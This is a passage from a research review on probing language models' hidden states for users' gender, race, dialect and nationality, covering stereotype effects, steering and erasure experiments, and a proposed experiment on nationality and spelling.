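These associations may not reflect a representation of the user. In "I work as a nanny", the word "nanny" might shift the gender probe regardless of who the nanny is. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that their probes could tell users from other people when the attributes were explicit, with prompts such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". The same check for occupations would compare "I work as a nanny" with "My neighbour works as a nanny". If both sentences shifted the probe equally, the probe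 would be detecting a stereotype about the job.

### Stereotyped topics that override a stated identity

A user's interests can also conflict with what they have said about themselves. To study this, Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates in *Reading Between the Prompts*. Each conversation starts with an introduction that either states an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or reveals nothing. It then has six rounds of small talk about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items discussed are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users.

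They trained their probes only on the introductions (442 to 1,282, depending on the attribute), using the hidden state at the end of the sentence that Chen and colleagues inserted. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. They then applied the probes later in the conversations and averaged the results over the last five layers.

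When users had stated nothing about their identity, Gemma's probe labelled them Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

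Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not remove it. For white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39%. The effect was weaker in Llama, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Some of this may come from applying the probes to texts unlike their training data. The probes were trained on single introductions, and after six rounds of conversation their predictions could be odd even without stereotypes. In neutral conversations, the predictions became more random for most attributes in Gemma, and drifted towards labelling users as children in both Gemma and Llama. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the effect is still real. The neutral conversations were just as long, so length cannot explain the jump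 from 7.4% to 98.8%. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured each model's surprisal at the name of each group after the inserted sentence, which requires no probe, and stereotypes affected this too.

A nationality probe could go wrong in the same way. If a user from Leeds says at the start that they are British, then spends an hour asking about dumplings and Mandarin lessons, the probe may gradually shift towards predicting "Chinese".

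### Style and dialect

Probes can detect writing style almost perfectly if researchers make it strong enough, though it is a subtler cue than an interest in miso soup. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one that earlier research associates with women and the other with men. The first adds hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"), and the second removes them. In a further experiment, they added an instruction to sign off with one of 20 common first names.

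Logistic regressions trained at each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, on hidden states averaged over all tokens, predicted style more accurately than the gender of the sign-off name. Accuracy peaked at layer 5 for both, at 0.988 for style and 0.717 for gender. Style also affected the formality and complexity of the model's replies, while the name had virtually no effect.

Van Koevering and Field conclude that the model encodes explicit gender cues more weakly than style. Averaging over tokens could account for much of the gap between their probes, because it dilutes a name far more than a style that runs through the whole request. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes used only the hidden state of the last token in a short message about the user's name, and they separated men's from women's names almost perfectly. The two studies use different models and scores, but the contrast suggests that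 Van Koevering and Field's 0.717 reflects the averaging as much as the model.

The style score also needs a text-only baseline. GPT-4 inserted known types of words, and Van Koevering and Field used simple pattern matching to confirm that the two versions differed in how they used these words, so a classifier that only counts words would probably do very well. The probe was at chance at layer 0 and jumped to 0.962 at layer 1, even though the average of the word embeddings at layer 0 should already reveal the extra hedges and tag questions. That jump needs an explanation before anyone treats it as evidence about where the model processes style.

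Changes in spelling may have much less effect on how a model represents a user. An informal experiment in August 2026 edited 48 everyday messages one feature at a time, giving 520 pairs, and measured how much each edit changed the outputs of probes for a user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding one emoji flipped the gender prediction in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Switching from American to British spelling barely changed any of the five outputs. None of the probes was for nationality, and a gender probe has no obvious reason to respond to "colour". The hidden states could still encode the spelling difference along another direction.

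Dialects differ in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used reasoning problems written in both Standard American English and African American English. Both versions of a problem have the same topic, so a probe cannot use topic to tell them apart. Yang trained a logistic regression to identify the dialect from the hidden state at the step where the model gives its answer. Across nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy was between 99.0% and 100%, where chance is 50%.

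A tokenizer may split "buildin'" into several pieces but keep "building" whole, so the probes might have been detecting how the text was split. To test this, Yang fed the models the same problems one character at a time. Accuracy fell to 86.4% for the smallest Gemma but stayed above 94% for the other eight models. The probes can therefore detect the dialect without the usual differences in tokenization, although the words still differ.

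The probes might be detecting unusual text in general. In Yang's tests, the African American English versions were harder for language models to predict, by an average of 0.56 nats (about 0.81 bits) per token. A simple control would be to run the dialect probe on Standard American English problems with random typing errors, which also make text harder to predict. If the probe labelled these problems African American English, it would be detecting unpredictable text instead of dialect.

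Regional accents were much harder to decode from speech. Rahul and colleagues probed Gemma 4 12B with 4,620 recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud, labelled with eight dialect regions. The best probe, at layer 10 of 48, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.25. This is roughly twice the score of about 0.125 expected from guessing at random among eight equally common regions, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.035 from always choosing the most common region.

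Rahul and colleagues grouped the split by speaker, which was essential because another of their probes identified the individual speaker with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6.

### Reviews and posts by real authors

In the studies above, the researchers chose the cue or, for speech, the sentences. Texts that people wrote for their own purposes are a harder test. In the first large test of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, Lauscher and colleagues probed RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, for the gender and age of people who wrote product reviews and the gender of people who posted on Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy. They averaged the hidden states over each text. Their probe was a two-layer neural network, so a good score does not show that the information was linearly decodable.

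Scores depended heavily on who was writing. RoBERTa-large's F1 for gender was 80.7 on Facebook posts by public figures but 57.3 on posts by members of the US Congress. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that gender shows less in formal writing.

The higher figure is hard to interpret. Women wrote 67% of the public figures' posts in the full collection. If a sample has the same balance, always answering "woman" gives an F1 of 80 for women alone, or 40 when averaged over both genders. The paper labels its measure only "F1", so it is unclear which baseline applies. Public figures also post many times, so the score may depend on whether the split kept each author's posts together.

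Probes did better on models trained on more text. Lauscher and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. Average F1 rose by only 0.3 points between 100 million and 1 billion words, then by 8.6 points between 1 billion and 30 billion. Today's models train on far more text, so probes might recover much more about authors from their hidden states.

### Real conversations with chatbots

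*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tests this expectation on current models. Neplenbroek and colleagues used two collections of English conversations with self-reported attributes:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,011 | 26,521 |
| Participants | 1,500, from 75 countries | 1,220, from India and the US |
| How conversations began | Participants chose what to say, sometimes within a theme | Mostly with one of 560 set prompts |

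For each attribute, the researchers trained two linear probes at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token's hidden state. One probe used every class in the data, such as all the age groups. The other used equal numbers of examples from two classes, often chosen to be far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and users over 55.

The best macro F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 with all classes and around 70 with two balanced classes, where random guessing gives 50. Most probes beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common class at some later layers, but Gemma's probe for education on PRISM did not. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

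These scores may still be too high. PRISM has more than five conversations per participant, and Community Alignment has more than 20. Without a train-test split grouped by participant, the probes could have scored higher by identifying individual participants.

A much larger model did little better when asked directly. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6 and asked it to choose the user's group for seven attributes. It scored higher than always guessing the most common group would have for only two of them, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). For ethnicity it scored 68.4, while always answering "white" would have scored 73.2. These results suggest that many of the conversations contain few clues, so the low probe scores do not necessarily mean that the models overlooked something.

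### Birth region and residence region

The same study includes the closest thing to a test of nationality. On PRISM, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained balanced probes to distinguish users born in Europe from users born in the Americas, and did the same for where users live. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict and the best balanced scores were around 70, so neither region probe can have scored much above that. By comparison, Jackson and colleagues' persona probe had a cross-validated accuracy of 97%.

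Even a score near 70 could reflect something other than origin. PRISM users in the Americas discuss abortion more often than other users do, so a probe could gain several points by detecting that topic. The categories are also broad, since a Canadian and a Brazilian share a label. A more precise test would take PRISM users from two English-speaking countries, match them by topic, and compare the probe with a classifier that counts character sequences, which would detect spellings such as "colour".

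*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trains probes at every layer of Gemma 2 9B to identify the country a statement is about, rather than the user's region. It also gives instructions for rewriting the statements without country names, nationality adjectives or place names, while keeping the rest of the meaning. The same edits could be made to users' messages to test a region probe. If the probe's score fell sharply, it had been relying on the places users mentioned.

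### Topic as a stand-in for demographics

Weak probes do not rule out unequal treatment, because a model can respond to something correlated with a group. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations and compared the advice from Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. Advice differed most by birth region, residence region and ethnicity, but the differences were small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and never by more than $883. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

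To find out what drives the larger differences, they fitted a regression that predicts the advice from the topic, the user's demographics, and measures of emotion, politeness, readability and vocabulary. Many of these features overlap, so they used a method called ElasticNet, which minimises

loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the average advice in conversation i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and βⱼ is the weight of feature j. The two penalties, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂, shrink the weights and set many of them to zero.

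In the Community Alignment data, topics always had the largest weights. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salaries, and those about tight budgets or job hunting lowered them. Participants mostly received their opening prompts at random, so the topic could reveal little about who they were. This makes its effect on the advice hard to attribute to hidden inferences about the user's group.

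The pattern was less consistent on PRISM, which has only 22 broad topics. For Qwen's salary advice, the largest weight was $68 for a topic, $54 for a demographic group and $104 for a category of words.

A simpler comparison pairs up PRISM users and measures how much Gemma's salary recommendations differ between them:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
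| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group discussing the same topic differ by nearly $1,500, so most of the variation comes from something other than group or topic. Changing the topic adds between $173 and $194 to that difference, while changing the group adds only between $4 and $25.

When users choose their own topics, groups may get different advice because they ask about different things. Younger PRISM users ask about finding work more often, which helps explain why they receive slightly lower salary recommendations. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by a median of 15%. A model can therefore treat groups differently without representing them, and if a probe trained on the same conversations seems to detect age, it may be detecting job hunting instead.

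### Why scores fall as cues become less explicit

The simplest explanation is that fewer texts contain a usable clue, which lowers the best possible score, as ambiguous sentences do in dialect identification. With two equally common groups, a probe can reach 70% accuracy if only 40% of texts contain a decisive clue and it guesses on the rest. Many weak clues spread across all the texts could produce the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

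Another reason is that synthetic text is written to fit a label. Van Koevering and Field's rewrites contain far more hedges than most people use, and Chen and colleagues' role-played users were so stereotyped that a word-count classifier did as well as their probes. Real users differ within each group, and most want help with everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe or fixing a spreadsheet.

Real writing can reveal an author's native language. In Zhang and Salle's study, GPT-4 identified it very accurately from essays by real test-takers. But those essays are long and full of grammatical clues, while a chat message is often a line or two.

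The position a probe reads from also affects its results. Neplenbroek and colleagues' 2025 probes used an inserted sentence, but their probes on real conversations did not. Adding one might raise the scores on PRISM, though Kimi's results suggest the improvement would be limited.

No study has tested the same type of probe on the same model with both explicit statements and ordinary conversation. The existing studies differ in attribute, model, token position and measure of success, so it is uncertain how much probe performance drops between the two. A study could measure the drop by taking real conversations in which users state their nationality, deleting the statement, the place names and the distinctive spellings in turn, and training a new probe after each deletion.

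### Layer curves

The best layer for decoding a social attribute depends on the cue. Gender was easiest to decode at layer 5 of 28 from writing style, at layer 8 of 48 from a voice, and around layer 20 of 40 in Magistral when users stated their gender, race and class. On real conversations, probes beat the baselines only in some of the later layers. The best layers differ partly because a probe on the last token relies on attention to move the cue there, while a probe on averaged tokens does not.

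The curves for syntax also have broad plateaus, and probes for both syntax and social attributes often do best in the middle layers. But parts of speech tend to become decodable in earlier layers than sentence structure, and probes have found no comparable order among social attributes.

Lauscher and colleagues compared probes for authors' gender and age with a control task, judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Scores for gender and age varied much less across layers than scores for grammar. They usually rose slightly towards the top, though in one version of DeBERTa the lower layers often did better. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that information about authors is much less localised than information about grammar. Some of the flatness may reflect weak signals, since the differences between layers were small compared with the variation between runs.

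Yang found that a dialect can remain decodable even where the model represents two versions of a text similarly. The average hidden states of matched texts in two dialects started far apart, grew much more alike in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output. Yet probes at the answer step could identify the dialect almost perfectly, because a linear probe can detect a small, consistent difference even between highly similar states.

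| Study | What the probe predicts, and from what | Model | Hidden state | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Gender, race and class, from explicit statements | Four models, 1B to 24B | Last token | 13 to 33 | AUC 0.921–0.999 |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2025 | Age, gender, race and status, from introductions | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B | End of an inserted sentence | Reached before the second half | Accuracy 100% |
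| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Gender and race, from names | Magistral 24B | Last token | 20 of 40, fixed in advance | AUC 0.989 and 0.984 |
| Van Koevering and Field | Gender-associated style, from rewritten requests | Llama 3.2 3B | Average of all tokens | 5 of 28 | Accuracy 98.8% |
| Van Koevering and Field | Gender of a sign-off name | Llama 3.2 3B | Average of all tokens | 5 of 28 | Accuracy 71.7% |
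| Yang | Dialect, from matched problems | Nine models, 1B to 12B | Answer step | – | Accuracy 99–100% |
| Rahul and colleagues | Dialect region (eight classes), from speech | Gemma 4 12B | Average of audio tokens | 10 of 48 | Macro F1 0.25 |
| Lauscher and colleagues | Gender, from Facebook posts | RoBERTa-large | Average of all tokens | Last layer used | F1 0.57–0.81 |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026 | User attributes, from real conversations | Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B | Last token | Later layers | Macro F1 about 0.40 with all classes, 0.70 with two |

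## Testing whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Jackson and colleagues left this step to future work, but others have tried it on parts of speech, on users' race, gender and age, and on knowledge about cultures.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

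Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

1. Choose a layer and a direction v of length 1, such as the difference between the average hidden states of British and Chinese texts.
2. At that layer, add αv to the hidden state of each new token before the next layer processes it.
3. Let the model write, and repeat with several values of α, including negative ones.
4. Do the same with random directions of length 1.

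Without the last step, a researcher can't tell whether the output changed because of this direction or because any change of that size to the hidden state would have altered it.

Erasure instead removes whatever the hidden state has along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v = (I − vvᵀ)h

Projecting out the direction v = (1, 0) changes the hidden state (3, 2) to (0, 2). One such projection seldom removes a property, because a new probe can often find it along another direction. Researchers therefore use iterative nullspace projection, in which they train a probe, project out its weights, and repeat on what remains until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

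Setting a hidden state's component along v to zero can disturb the model more than is needed to remove the difference between groups. If British texts average 10 along v and Chinese texts average 12, zero is far outside the model's usual range. Setting the component to 11 for both groups removes the difference with much less disturbance.

Patching copies a hidden state from one prompt into another:

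1. Run the model on the British prompt and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on the Chinese prompt, and overwrite the hidden state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue, and measure some feature m of the output.

share of the difference transferred = (m_patched − m_Chinese) / (m_British − m_Chinese)

Suppose 90% of the relevant words have British spelling after the British prompt and 30% after the Chinese one. If the patch raises the second figure to 75%, it has transferred (75 − 30) / (90 − 30), or three-quarters of the difference. Patching has an advantage over steering because a patched hidden state always has values that the model itself produces. But the patch copies everything that differs between the two prompts at that position, so the prompts should differ only in nationality.

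### Removing parts of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They removed each property from the last layer and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
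|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the drop came mainly from the missing part-of-speech information.

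Phrase boundaries are the case in which a probe can decode information that the model does not use. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. This result applies only to the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing random directions instead did almost as much damage.

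In this test BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removal lowered accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decoded parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be a poor place to test whether the model uses the information.

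Later layers can also recover information that a researcher has erased. Elazar and colleagues left the input words unmasked and removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Similarly, if a researcher studying personas erases nationality from the generated tokens at layer 18, attention at layer 19 can retrieve it from the word "Chinese" in the prompt.

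### When a probe removes the wrong thing

Erasure works only if the probe identifies the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. Their proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If another feature predicts the labels of those examples, the probe can widen the margin by giving that feature some weight.

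They illustrate the damage with a classifier that predicts someone's profession from a hidden state with two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. The classifier is fair because it uses only the sign of the first number. Suppose the gender probe, which should have weights (0, 1), learns (0.6, 0.8) instead. Projecting out that direction changes two people of the same profession as follows:

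| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Second person | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

The projection was meant to remove gender, but it has given the first number a different sign for each person. The classifier was fair before, and now assigns them different professions purely because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether removing a concept can lower the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use it. Their classifiers had no opportunity to learn the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. One classifier predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, and another predicted a tweet's sentiment. The researchers then used iterative projection to remove the author's gender from the first and race from the second. Whenever the concept was correlated with the main task in the data used for removal, accuracy on that task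 eventually fell below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used gender and race.

Random directions do not protect against this error, because they are unlikely to overlap with the main task as much as a slanted probe does. Balancing the concept against everything else in the training data is better protection. Jackson and colleagues' texts are already balanced for topic.

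### Steering user attributes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered gender and class as well as race. The race direction moved the model's guesses about the user's parents between Nigeria and France, the gender direction changed its guesses about whether the user was named Luna or Max, and the class direction changed its guesses about whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. They collected 100 answers at each steering strength, and their curves show the guesses shifting steadily from one answer to the other.

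They report no comparison with a random direction, which would show whether the race direction has an unusually large effect. The reversal when α changes sign doesn't show this, because almost any direction that favours one of two answers when added will favour the other when subtracted. The questions are also narrow, since each asks for a guess about the user. A change in medical or career advice would be better evidence that the direction matters in ordinary conversations.

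Chen and colleagues used more practical questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They wrote 30 for each of four attributes. They then steered layers 20 to 29 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat towards contrasting groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 judged which of the two answers fitted which group, a task in which guessing would succeed half the time.

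They compared two sets of probe directions, moving the hidden states equally far with each:

| Where the probe was trained | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's last message | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Inserted sentence about the user | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |

Steering with the first set of probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions, and steering with the second set succeeded on 105, even though the second set, trained at the inserted sentence, decodes the attributes slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first set steers better because those probes learned from hidden states that the model was using for many different requests. The comparison shows that the choice of direction matters, though a random direction would have been a more basic control.

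Some of the effects were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) used steering to correct the model when a user's interests had shifted it towards a stereotyped group. They added to the hidden states a multiple of the probe's weights for the identity the user had stated. The stated group then had the lowest surprisal of all the groups in more than 77% of conversations, and in 100% for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated identity more often when answering questions.

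With stronger steering, the answers eventually consisted only of the group's name. This suggests that the direction partly promotes the name itself, which would fit how the probes were trained, at a point where the next word should be the name of a group. Surprisal was measured at the same point, so some of the improvement may come from making that one word more likely.

Steering towards the probe's "no information" class worked much less well. It lowered the likelihood of the stereotyped group for some attributes, but the models generally mentioned that group even more often when answering indirect questions. A direction that separates uninformative introductions from informative ones may not cancel a stereotype that builds up later.

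### Why successful steering does not show normal use

Steering can change an output through a feature unrelated to the attribute. In the earlier two-number example, changing the persona from British to Chinese adds (1, 0), but the nationality probe has weights (1, −1). Suppose the model's hedging depends only on the second number. Nationality never changes that number, so the model does not use nationality to decide how much to hedge. But a researcher who steers by adding 3 × (1, −1) lowers the second number by 3, which changes the hedging.

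The strength of the intervention also matters. If hidden states for British and Chinese texts normally differ by 2 along a direction, shifting them by 20 shows how the model behaves in a state it may never reach on its own.

A successful steering experiment shows that the direction can affect the output. To show that the model normally relies on it, researchers need a difference in output that already exists between ordinary prompts. They can then check whether removing the direction shrinks that difference, or whether shifting the hidden state along the direction by an amount typical of ordinary prompts reproduces it.

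Chen, Wu and colleagues use causal mediation analysis in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up to the steering study. This method estimates how much of a cue's effect on the output passes through a particular internal component. They conclude that directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status causally affect the responses of several open-weight chatbots, although their abstract gives no effect sizes.

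### Removing the effect of implicit cues

Yan and colleagues started from a difference that occurs without steering. They had GPT-4o write each conversation in matched versions, with and without demographic cues, ending in a request for five films. They used patching to find the layers where the cues most affected the recommendations. At those layers, they subtracted the hidden state of the neutral version from that of the version with cues.

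For cues associated with Black users, the size of this difference correlated with the change in the share of race-associated films recommended, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.85 across five models. Cues associated with white users produced no significant change in any model, and the correlations were weak. Since nobody had altered the hidden states, this is evidence about the models' normal behaviour.

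They then averaged the differences for each attribute, removed the part shared with a second attribute, and projected out the result:

h′ = (I − αvvᵀ)h

In Qwen3 8B with α = 5, the share of race-associated films fell by 0.128 (about 0.6 films per list of five) in conversations that also had age cues, and by 0.092 (about 0.5 films) in those that also had gender cues. A random direction of matched size changed the share by only 0.001, so the effect was specific to the identified direction.

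At that strength, however, the formula multiplies the component along v by 1 − 5, or −4. This reverses the signal and makes it four times as large, so the result partly reflects steering in the opposite direction, not just erasure. Exact erasure, with α = 1, had a smaller effect. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.6 points, compared with up to 2.8 points for α = 5.

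The intervention often moved recommendations further than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, by up to 9.2 times in Qwen3 8B. But that comparison is based on how similar the films' plot summaries are, which any disturbance can change. A stricter test counts the films associated with a group. In that test, removing an attribute's direction significantly reduced the matching films in 7 of 18 settings across three models, but it did so without affecting the other attribute in only 3 of those 7. In the best case, removing the gender direction from Mistral 7B lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated films by 0.004.

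Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may reflect the topic of the cues. For example, a user who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because the model stays on that topic, without inferring the user's race. They also did not test whether a probe could still detect the attribute afterwards.

### Separating recognition from bias

Removing demographic information altogether could stop a model from recognising identities when it should. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 9B that they could remove to reduce job stereotypes without harming the model's ability to associate names with race and gender.

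They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Setting a feature f to zero removes its contribution. Its effect on an answer y is

effect = log p(y | f) − log p(y | f set to 0)

They estimated this effect for every feature and removed the 100 features with the largest effects at each layer. To measure bias, they asked the model to assign a race or gender to each of 41 jobs and computed how far its answers were from an even split:

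bias = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the share in an even split. The bias is 0 if the answers match that split.

Removing the features that mattered most for linking names to race reduced racial bias about jobs by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Removing the equivalent features for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy by 0.8%. The name task controls for general damage, but none of the four feature sets compared was random.

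Shan and Mueller's conclusion that stereotyping and recognition are mechanistically independent is too strong for race. Removing only the features that two selection methods both chose increased racial bias by more than 95%, and removing another selection lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% with little reduction in bias. The successful race result also combines opposite changes, with bias falling for engineers and rising for janitors. Oddly, removing the features most important for recognising names barely affected recognition. Other features may have compensated, or the selected ones may not have been specific to race, since many responded to formal and technical language.

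The method did not work for education, where the reference was the actual distribution of qualifications in the US workforce. Removing the features with the largest effects increased bias by 75.5%, because the model started answering "Bachelor's" for too many jobs. Removing features chosen by their correlation with education levels reduced bias by about 31%. Shan and Mueller propose extending the work to nationality, which would require testing the selection method again.

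### Culture neurons

Two papers from 2025 look for individual neurons, here single numbers inside a layer, that support knowledge of a culture. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language. They recorded how often each neuron was active on texts from six cultures, scaled those frequencies to add up to one, and computed the entropy:

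entropy = −Σ qₘ log qₘ

Here qₘ is the scaled frequency for culture m. A neuron that is active mostly for one culture has low entropy. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons, used Wikipedia to select language neurons in the same way, and removed the language neurons from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

Setting those remaining neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B made texts from the matching culture harder to predict. The effect was about 76% as large as that of removing all the culture neurons. Predictions for texts from other cultures changed little, and removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. But each culture in the study has its own language, and a neuron that narrowly missed the 1% cutoff for language would still count as purely cultural. The percentages may therefore overstate how separate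 the culture and language neurons are.

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by their estimated effect on answers to English questions about everyday life in 16 countries. They filtered out neurons that mattered for the answer format or for simple reading exercises whose answer was a country name. A nationality study could use the same filter to discard components that respond only to the word "Chinese".

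Setting fewer than 1% of neurons to zero in Gemma 3 12B lowered accuracy on new cultural questions from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Setting random neurons to zero lowered it only to 63.6%. Scores on two general language tests barely changed. The effect was less specific in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on commonsense questions also fell, from 76.7% to 52.0%.

They also found neurons specific to single countries, including the UK and China. Removing a country's neurons hurt performance most on questions about that country. Related cultures share some of these neurons. For example, removing the Mexican neurons tended to hurt performance on questions about Spain more than on questions about any other country except Mexico.

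Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result in Gemma 3 12B, and the neurons they found in the attempt hardly affected scores on their questions. They suggest that those neurons may respond to word patterns typical of a culture's texts. Both papers also concern what a model knows about a culture, and a model could know what British families eat at Christmas without using the same neurons to write as a British academic.

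### An experiment on nationality and spelling

Spelling would be a good outcome to measure in an intervention on Gemma's academic personas because a program can count British and American forms. The measure could be the share of British forms among words spelled differently in the two varieties, such as "behaviour" and "behavior". Words ending in -ise or -ize need a separate count because some British publishers prefer -ize.

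The researcher should first check that the two personas spell differently without intervention. If they don't, there is no spelling difference for nationality to explain. Hedging is a less practical outcome to measure, because the small gap that Jackson and colleagues found between the personas' sentences could be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, detecting an intervention that halves it would take about 15,000 sentences per condition, or 2,400 introductions.

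If spelling does differ, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Write 200 new templates and combine each with matching British and Chinese personas. Use half to find the direction and half to test it.
2. At each layer, subtract the average hidden state of the Chinese texts from that of the British ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get v.
3. Generate the Chinese test texts again, moving each hidden state to the British average along v: h′ = h + (b − v · h)v, where b is that average. Change the tokens of the persona clause too, using their own averages, so that attention cannot bring the nationality back.
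4. Repeat with random directions, moving each hidden state equally far, and with the direction that separates students from postdocs.
5. Count the spellings and compute the share of the difference transferred, with a confidence interval that treats each template as one unit.

If v transfers three-quarters of the difference and the control directions transfer almost none, a change of natural size along v is enough to alter the spelling. Setting both personas to the same value along v should then make their spelling more alike. That would be direct evidence that the model normally uses v.

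If v has no effect, the researcher can patch in the persona clause's complete hidden states from the British prompt at every layer. This should transfer nearly all of the difference in output, because it is almost the same as editing the prompt. If it does, patching works and the model carries nationality information along directions other than v.

The direction might still represent only spelling. To find out, the researcher can also count place names and topic words, and apply the same change to an American persona. If only the spelling in the American texts becomes British, "British spelling" describes the direction more accurately than "British nationality".
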